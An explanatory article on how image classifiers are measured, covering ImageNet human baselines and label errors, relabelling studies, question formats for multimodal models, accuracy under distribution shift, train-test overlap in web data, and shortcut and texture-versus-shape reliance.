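The best-known human score on ImageNet comes mostly from one person's labels. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people label contest images while viewing the full list of 1,000 categories with sample pictures of each. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with up to five answers each, and had a top-5 error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%.

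The two people's error rates differed from each other by more than the better person's differed from GoogLeNet's, so 5.1% is a poor measure of human ability in general. It is also a top-5 error rate, so it can't be compared with a top-1 accuracy of 91%. The contest's 2017 winner, with a top-5 error of about 2.3%, beat both people at this task. But knowing dog breeds and remembering which 1,000 names are available help with the task, and an untrained person is bad at both.

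A model can match a person's accuracy and still fail on pictures that the person finds easy. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues that compared people with convolutional networks on a 16-category version of ImageNet. The networks made very similar errors to one another, but their errors overlapped with people's barely more than chance would predict.

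### What is wrong with the labels

Images that show several objects lower top-1 accuracy the most. One photograph labelled "ox" also contains a barn and a fence, both ImageNet categories, but a prediction of "barn" counts as wrong. Tsipras and colleagues re-labelled 10,000 validation images in 2020 and found, according to Peychev and colleagues, that top-1 accuracy was ten points lower on images with several objects than on images with one. When any object in the picture counted as a correct answer, the difference disappeared.

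Some categories also overlap or mean the same thing. ImageNet has both "notebook computer" and "laptop", as well as "African elephant", "Indian elephant" and "tusker", which means any animal with tusks. Peychev and colleagues treat every African elephant as a tusker, so they accept "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse, since a picture labelled "tusker" might show a boar.

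Some labels are wrong, and estimates of how many vary widely, even when they cite the same study. Peychev and colleagues cite Northcutt and colleagues (2021) for an error rate of over 5.8% in the validation set, while *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for about 20%. The lower figure counts only errors that an algorithm flagged and crowd workers then confirmed, so it misses any the algorithm overlooked.

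Several teams have tried to repair the labels, with different shortcuts to avoid checking everything by hand:

- In 2020, Beyer and colleagues compared the predictions of six models and asked people to label only the images on which the models disagreed. They dropped 3,163 images because the people disagreed too.
- Shankar and colleagues had experts review every prediction that 72 models made on 40,000 images from ImageNet and a newer test set.
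- In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues asked a panel of experts to examine 676 apparent mistakes by two of the best models. In 298 of them, or 44%, the model's answer was right, the image was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

Correcting the labels can change which model looks better. DINOv3 scores almost a percentage point below Perception Encoder on the original labels, but both score 90.4% on the labels from Beyer and colleagues.

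### Which errors remain

Expert panels are slow and do not always agree, so Peychev and colleagues wrote a program to sort errors and applied it to 962 models. It checks each error against a list of explanations, starting with the most forgivable:

1. The answer names an overlapping category, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
2. The answer names something else that is in the picture, such as the barn behind the ox.
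3. The answer is a close relative of the right category, such as "cornet" for a French horn.
4. The main object is not on ImageNet's list, and the model names something similar.
5. The picture shows an unusual example of its category.
6. The model names an object that often appears alongside the labelled one but is absent here.

The program that sorts classifiers' ImageNet errors counts an error as severe if it fits none of the milder types. One milder type is confusion between closely related categories. To identify these errors, the team grouped categories that an untrained person might confuse into 161 families. Another type involves objects that have no ImageNet category. For these, the program retrieves the ten most similar training images and checks whether they resemble the classifier's answer. A second model then looks for a better name outside ImageNet's list. For example, one photograph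 labelled "coral reef" showed two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, which have no ImageNet category, and the classifier called them "rock beauty", another fish.

Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Confusion between closely related categories accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on plants and animals and up to 50% of those on manufactured objects. Errors caused by misleading surroundings were more common for manufactured objects.

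Severe failures fell quickly as top-1 accuracy rose, and models trained on more data had fewer of them even at the same accuracy. So a large gain on ImageNet has generally meant a real improvement, despite the faults in the labels. However, the program that classifies the errors is lenient, because it always chooses the milder explanation when two are possible. It also uses "close relative" to describe how similar two things are, without considering the consequences of confusing them.

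### Re-labelling 625 categories

Kisel and colleagues produced the newest of these label sets, covering 31,250 validation images from 625 categories. They left out most wild animals, which only specialists can label reliably. Trained annotators marked every ImageNet category they could find in each picture. About 58% of the images had one valid category, 38% had several and 4% had none.

An answer counts as correct under the new labels if it matches any valid category, and pairs such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" are interchangeable. The table includes three multimodal models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and PaliGemma 2), each scored with the question format that suited it best. The last column covers 1,894 images where the annotators found exactly one valid category, which differed from the original label.

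| Model | Main source of training | Original labels | New labels | Images with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels after pretraining | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels and extra images | 88.2% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | Text and images | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | Text and images | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
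| PaliGemma 2 | Text and images | 37.1% | 47.9% | 24.8% |

Under the new labels, the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-4o shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7. Models that depended least on ImageNet's original labels gained the most, which suggests that the others had learned the labellers' habits along with the categories. EVA-02's results support this. Its accuracy stayed at 90% because two changes happened to cancel out. On 5.8% of the images it matched the original label but not the new ones, and on another 5.7% it was correct only under the new ones.

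These figures also suggest why scores have stalled near 91%. In 9.5% of the images, the annotators found at least one valid category, but the original label was not among them. A classifier that always gave an answer they accepted would therefore score at most about 90.5% on the original labels in these categories. To reach that score, it would also have to guess which of several objects the original labellers had in mind, and a model could exceed it only by reproducing their mistakes.

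The new labels may be biased towards the models' answers, because the annotators saw 20 model predictions while choosing categories. The scoring also counts every answer as correct on the 4% of images with no valid category. Excluding those images gives accuracies of 81.6% for GPT-4o and 89.6% for EVA-02, so this rule has little effect on the gap between them.

In a second, less reassuring check, annotators looked again at images where the new labels contradicted the original label and GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. They weren't told where each competing answer came from, and in about half of these cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the list. These were the hardest images in the set, so the overall error rate is much lower, but even careful people mislabel pictures of ordinary objects.

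### How the question changes the score

A multimodal model replies in free text, so researchers have to decide how to ask the question and how to match the reply to a category. Kisel and colleagues tried three formats and found large differences in accuracy.

Multiple choice is the easiest test format. On a sample of 625 images, one per category, GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random. On the same images, its score fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were categories that EVA-02 tended to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 categories.

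When given the full list, the model may reply with a name that is not on it. GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 26.8%. Earlier studies marked all such replies wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead turned each reply into a text embedding and picked the category name with the nearest embedding, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%.

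In the third format, the model gets no list. It names what it sees, and the program again picks the nearest category name. This was LLaVA-OneVision's best format, at 62.0%, but GPT-4o's score dropped to 70.9%. Everyday chatbot use is closest to this format, so a multiple-choice score would greatly exaggerate how well GPT-4o does in everyday use.

### Right once or right every time

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures and some with text only. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

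The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the test can measure consistency. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

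Simple arithmetic accounts for much of a drop like this. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The 97% figure is relevant to someone who asks once about a holiday photograph, but for an automated system that checks thousands of pictures a day, the relevant figure is how often it gets several in a row right.

All five models reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all the models tested. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text or symbols.

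Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. It also does not involve choosing among 1,000 categories, and its scores can't be compared with GPT-4o's 82.4% on ImageNet.

### What an average hides

A model's overall score can hide a serious weakness in one area. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models on 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 65.6%, but it solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, compared with 83.4% of those about fine differences between similar things. Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max scored slightly lower overall, at 63.9%, but higher than Astra on recognising objects, actions and colours.

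The team counted a question as solved if any of three tries was correct, which raises these scores, but it had removed questions that models found easy, which lowers them. The overall score also depends heavily on the mix of questions, since 71% of them involve reading text or interpreting structured material such as charts. A different mix could have put Qwen-3.8-Max first.

On ImageNet, a model that gets every image of one category wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. In principle, a classifier could score 91% by classifying every image correctly in 910 categories and none in the other 90.

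An average also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two classifiers identify 20 species of snake, and each is tested on 50 photographs per species. The first mixes up two harmless species and gets 25 photographs of each wrong. The second labels 45 of the 50 viper photographs as a harmless snake and makes five other mistakes. Both make 50 errors in 1,000 photographs, so both are 95% accurate, but the first would be far safer for anyone deciding whether to pick up a snake.

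Averaging the accuracies for each species still gives 95%, because every species has the same number of photographs. A table showing how often each species gets each name reveals the difference, because it shows that the second classifier's accuracy on vipers is 10%.

A table of accuracy by category needs enough photographs of the categories that matter. With ImageNet's 50 per category, a measured accuracy of 90% for one category is compatible with a true accuracy from about 79% to 96%.

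## How much accuracy is lost when the images change?

A classifier's accuracy usually falls by several percentage points on new ordinary photographs, even when people collect them the same way as the originals. It often falls further on drawings, photographs taken from unusual angles and pictures of poorer households' belongings. These losses have shrunk since 2019, mostly because models now train on a much wider range of pictures. It is harder to tell whether the newer models can handle unfamiliar images or were just trained on more kinds of image.

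### A second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing models on new photographs. Developers had been comparing and tuning their models on the same ImageNet validation photographs for almost ten years. The team downloaded candidate photographs from the photo site Flickr, using only those uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's, because cars and mobile phones had changed since then.

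At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each candidate image under the original ImageNet instructions. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it as showing the category. To make the new set as hard as the old one, the team matched the selection frequencies of the two sets within each category. The finished set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images, ten per category.

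Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model of the time from 82.9% to 72.2%. That model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

change in error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

- The adaptivity gap is the flattering effect of tuning models on the old photographs again and again.
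- The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new photographs.
- The generalisation gap is the luck of which photographs ended up in the new set.

Luck cannot explain the drop, because a sample of 10,000 photographs is accurate to within about one point either way. Over-tuning should have shown up as newer models gaining less on the new photographs than on the old ones, and the opposite happened. Across models with original accuracies from 21% to 83%, the results lie close to a straight line:

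new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old photographs, models gained 1.11 points on the new ones, and their ranking barely changed. Over-tuning to the old photographs could still explain an equal drop in every model's accuracy, which this test would not detect. But the drop is more likely due to differences between the two sets of photographs.

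Two other selections from the same Flickr pool show how much the choice of photographs matters. When the team used the ten pictures per category that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. With pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower, and on ImageNet-V2 it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them, about as much as it differs among all the convolutional networks in the study that improved on AlexNet.

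### Why the new photographs were harder

Most of the drop came from the matching step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would select a picture. A picture that 60% of people would select gets at least eight votes out of ten about one time in six. ImageNet's photographs had already passed one round of selection, while the Flickr candidates were probably less clear on average, so a larger share of the candidates with eight votes had reached that number by luck.

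The paper compares this to sorting coins. Suppose one pile of coins always lands heads and another pile is fair. After ten flips each, a few of the fair coins will have landed heads every time, so their records will look the same as those of the rigged coins. But they will still have only an even chance of landing heads on each of the next ten flips.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph from both sets to 40 new workers. The workers selected the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-V2 photographs 80.7% of the time, although the first measurement had put ImageNet-V2 slightly ahead. Adjusting for the new selection rates cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Rates based on 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for that noise with a statistical model reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

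About eight points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy come from photographs that people select less readily, and 3.6 remain unexplained. ImageNet-V2 is therefore weak evidence that classifiers fail on new photographs of equal difficulty, but good evidence that slightly less clear photographs reduce these classifiers' accuracy more than people's. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

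### Accuracy above the line

A model that does well on old photographs generally does well on new ones too, so a high score on a changed test set may only mean that the model is good overall. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still has the higher score on the changed images, but it lost 14 points and the other lost five. To separate the two effects, they fit a line to ordinary models and measure how far a given model lies above it:

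effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy predicted by the line

Meta's encoder DINOv3 scores 88.4% on the original validation set and 81.4% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts an ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 1.11 × 88.4 − 20.2 = 77.9%, so the encoder's effective robustness is 81.4 − 77.9 = 3.5 points.

That figure is uncertain, because none of the models used to fit the line scored above 83%. Recht and colleagues also found that their results fit a line better on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. A line on that scale through the results for AlexNet and the best model of the time predicts about 79% for DINOv3. By that estimate, its effective robustness is only about two points.

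Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most methods for improving robustness left a model about as accurate on changed images as its accuracy on the original test set would predict. Methods that protected against artificial noise and blur gave little or no protection against naturally different photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural changes, and only modestly. Three of the best models trained this way scored one to two percentage points higher than predicted, while one trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection scored slightly lower.

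A model can also score higher than the line predicts and still be a worse choice. On a test of nearly identical video frames, models trained to withstand deliberately altered images beat the line's prediction by 6.7 points on average. But those based on ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version of that network, because this training had lowered their overall accuracy.

### Drawings, blur and odd angles

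ImageNet-V2 changes as little as possible. Other test sets keep ImageNet's category names and change the pictures a great deal:

- ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog, snow and compression damage to ordinary ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the objects.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
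- ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles.

Researchers still rely on these sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A to test ways of adjusting a model while it is in use.

Siméoni and colleagues trained linear probes on ImageNet's ordinary photographs and tested them on all these sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives an error score. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP are two other large encoders that learned from captioned images. The scores for ViT-22B come from its developers, who used a slightly different procedure.

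| Encoder | Original | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
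| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| ViT-22B | 89.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 | – |

Subtracting one column of scores from another can mislead because the test sets differ in how many categories they cover. DINOv3 scores higher on the paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs, but ImageNet-R covers only 200 categories, which gives the model fewer wrong answers to choose from. ImageNet-A also covers only 200.

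Comparisons within a column are safer, and they reveal differences that the original test set doesn't show. DINOv3 beats its predecessor DINOv2 by 1.1 points on the original photographs and by 12.6 points on ObjectNet. EVA-CLIP and AIMv2 tie at 87.9% on the original set but differ by seven points on ImageNet-A. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on the original set but loses much more accuracy when images have noise, blur or bad weather.

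The best scores on changed images are far higher than they were a few years ago. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that an older encoder trained only on ImageNet scored 23.9% on ImageNet-A and 25.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, while OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned web images, scored 63.8% and 66.4%.

Two of these tests have known quirks. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored close to chance, while accuracy climbed steeply for models better than ResNet-50. A low score on this set is weak evidence of how often hard photographs turn up in practice. On ObjectNet, part of the original drop came from giving classifiers whole scenes with several objects. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, isolated the objects and recovered about 10% to 15% of the reported loss, but a large drop remained.

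### Have the models already seen the test?

Models trained on web pictures may do better on drawings because the variety of those pictures helped them learn to recognize objects in any style, or because the pictures already included many drawings. Only the first explanation predicts that the models will also do better on kinds of images missing from their training data.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to which images the model trained on. Its experiments ruled out the number of images, the use of captions and the contrastive loss as main causes.

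In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP generalizes well because its training data contains near copies of the test images. They found near duplicates of about 3% of ImageNet-Sketch's drawings in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet and deleted the 8.3 million that resembled a test drawing more closely than any ImageNet training picture did.

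Removing near copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and training it again from scratch lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. Near copies therefore account for about five points of CLIP's 36-point advantage over such a model.

The deletion removed only drawings that closely matched test drawings, so the result was weaker evidence of real generalisation than it first appeared. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted the collection by style instead. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics) or unclear cases, and used them to build and check classifiers that sorted the rest. They found that the collection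 pruned in 2023 still contained at least 11 million renditions.

They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million images that were all photographs and another on 57 million random images from the same collection:

| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% |

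When the training set contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The proportion lost was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs of the same sort would probably not close the gap. However, the encoders were small, and nobody has repeated the experiment with billions of images.

The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent. CLIP needs training pictures in a style similar to that of the test pictures, but they don't have to be near copies. Training on photographs still helps a little with drawings, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score.

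The dispute is less settled for hard photographs. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as models trained on everything, so renditions in the training data cannot explain CLIP's advantage there. Web photographs may include many odd angles and cluttered scenes. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted in 2023 that "photographs like those in ImageNet-A" are much harder to define and remove than drawings.

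Having the right style in the training data may not be enough. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studied models trained on a style and on a category but never on the two together, such as sketches of cats and photographs of dogs but no sketches of dogs. The models succeeded only when the training data included a variety of styles. Even then, they sometimes did worse on the missing combination than on a style entirely absent from training. By the same logic, a model trained on many night-time pictures and many pictures of cyclists could still be weak on cyclists at night.

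### Distortions that the web does not contain

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced six distortions too strange to be common online. Three of them rebuild each picture as a mosaic of other photographs, shift strips of it sideways like a broken video signal, or redraw it in short vertical lines. The other three cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other photographs (called stickers), or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion comes in five strengths, and the task is to choose among 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair.

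The team tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click an answer.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Shifted strips | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
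| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% across all six tests, compared with 55.2% for the best human results and 47.0% for the average person. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on distorted pictures. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, about level with the best people. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%, although it correctly names 81% of normal ImageNet photographs. Random guessing among the 16 categories would score 6%.

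This is the best evidence that large models can cope with changes they have not trained on, but the comparison with people has some limits. Each person was tested on only two of the distortions, so the human score for each distortion comes from about six people, who had to answer quickly. The models beat people by the most when shapes, stickers or a checkerboard hid or disrupted the object. At the strongest setting, shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the remaining bits of background. Models and people also tended to misclassify different pictures.

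Training on the same kinds of distortion still helps a great deal. One large encoder scored 99.8% on the undistorted pictures and about 57% on the distorted ones. After fine-tuning on other photographs with the same six distortions, it scored about 88% on the distorted pictures. These pictures therefore held enough information for many more correct answers, but the encoder could use it only after fine-tuning.

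### New cameras and later years

Computer-generated distortions are easy to control, but a classifier in the field is more often given images from a new camera, a new place or a later year, where several properties of the images change at once. WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collects ten datasets with such shifts, including one of tissue slides from different hospitals.

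One dataset comes from 323 camera traps, which photograph animals as they walk past. Models are trained on pictures from some traps and tested on pictures from others, where the vegetation, lighting and mix of species differ. A ResNet-50 correctly classified about 76% of pictures from familiar traps and about 72% from new ones.

The drop was larger on the benchmark's main score for this dataset, which gives every species equal weight and penalises both missed animals and false identifications. The same network fell from about 47 to 31 out of 100, because it did much worse on species that rarely appear. Later teams fine-tuned versions of CLIP and raised the scores at both familiar and new traps, but scores remained lower at the new ones.

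Another WILDS dataset tests whether models can identify the use of land or buildings in satellite images. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. The baseline network's accuracy fell from about 60% on images from the training years to 53% on the later ones, and to about 32% on later images of Africa. Neither the passage of time nor the change of region fully explains the low accuracy on African images, since the training set also had fewer of them.

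### The same object in other homes

Everyday objects also differ between places. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, each labeled with the household's income. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), it covers 270 topics and monthly incomes from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six recognition systems, including commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM, on these photographs. All six did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500 a month.

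Accuracy drops partly because the objects themselves look different across incomes and regions. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compared labelled features of photographs and found that floors in poor and rich homes differ most in texture, and kitchen sinks in shape. Photographs of chickens from Asia and Europe differ in the birds' colour and how much of the bird is visible.

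The measured accuracy gap between rich and poor homes includes disagreements about names as well as failures to recognise objects. Dollar Street labels a straw mat "bed" if a family sleeps on it, so a model that predicts "straw mat" is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object. *Culture Affordance Atlas* proposes describing such objects by their use, for example "object used for sleeping", and recording the object's own name separately.

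*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) examined nearly 100 models and found that as ImageNet accuracy rose, scores on the usual altered test sets improved about 2.5 times as fast as scores on photographs taken in different parts of the world. The difference in accuracy between regions was three times as large for the strongest models as for the weakest.

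Newer encoders have the same weakness. Tschannen and colleagues reported that one version of SigLIP 2 named 55.2% of Dollar Street objects correctly in zero-shot classification, up from 52.1% for the matching version of its predecessor. The gap between income groups narrowed only slightly. The same encoder reached 94.9% on GeoDE, another set of objects photographed around the world, so accuracy depended far more on the test set than on which of the two models was used.

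*STAMP* (2026), which introduces a method for predicting how well models will do on unfamiliar images, tested models on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Models that did better overall were more accurate for every income group, but the gains were larger for richer households.

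## Which features of an image do the models rely on?

Image classifiers use the shapes of object parts, surface textures, backgrounds and faint traces left by the camera. Experiments show that each of these can change a model's answer. Estimates of how much each one matters differ widely, partly because the tests measure different things.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

The training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct label, whichever part of the image produced it. Using any feature that predicts the label therefore lowers the loss. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the category.

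Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model that has learned nothing gives each animal a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If it learns only to detect grass, and gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 on grass and 0.05 on sand, its average loss falls by about 70%, to 0.20. Grass is also easier to detect than an animal that may be lying down or facing away. Cows on sand and camels on grass still push the model to learn about the animals, but they make up only one picture in 20.

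A test on 1,000 new photographs of cows might then give these results:

| Where the cow is | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On grass | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| On a beach | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 946 | 94.6% |

The average accuracy is 94.6% despite the failure on beaches, because few of the test photographs show a beach. In a place where half the cows stand on the beach, the same model would be right only 64% of the time. Researchers who study shortcuts therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is 30% here.

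*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that networks tend to rely on simple features even when a more complex one predicts the label better. In ImageNet, for example, graffiti often appears on freight cars, and in the web collection LAION, pictures of cardboard boxes often carry watermarks. In medicine, a marker on an X-ray can reveal which hospital took it. Such shortcuts do no harm while the correlation holds, so a test set with the same correlations as the training set will not expose them.

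### Cat shapes with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested researchers' long-held assumption that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used a style-transfer program to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The images combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures.

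People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images, and the team mapped their ImageNet answers to the 16 categories. The table covers only the answers that matched the shape or the texture.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
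| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The training data strongly affected this preference. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the standard network, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was lower, at 60.2% compared with 76.1%.

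Ordinary ImageNet training might favour texture because tiny patches of ordinary photographs contain much of the information needed to name the object. In another experiment, a network that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide, without using their arrangement, still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet. The same design reached only 10.0% on the repainted images.

### Removing one cue at a time

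Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and tested 20 people as well as the models. Each cue had its own treatment:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a grid of three by three pieces and shuffled them.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they shuffled a grid of six by six pieces, each about 37 pixels wide.
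- To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
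| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most, for every model and for people. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with reduced texture, but only 28% on images with intact textures and broken-up local shapes. Better training more than doubled that 28% without changing the network's design.

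The features a model relies on depend on what the images show. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour usually hurt performance more than it did with everyday photographs. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense because fields and housing estates are repeated patterns. Texture and colour are shortcuts only when they aren't part of what defines the category.

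### Why the two tests disagree

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a model follows when two cues, such as shape and texture, indicate different categories. The suppression test measures how much accuracy a model loses when one cue is weak. A model can follow texture when the two conflict and still recognise most pictures without texture, because shape is enough to identify them.

The cue-conflict test also favoured texture for the networks and shape for people. Burgert and colleagues point out that the transferred "texture" included colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background, so it filled much more of the picture than the object did. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing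 the conflicting texture from outside the object substantially raised the measured preference for shape across 86 networks.

A ratio of shape answers to texture answers also doesn't show how often a model recognises either. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, which gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet category for the cue-conflict images, they named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. Most of their answers matched neither, and the well-known shape and texture percentages leave those answers out.

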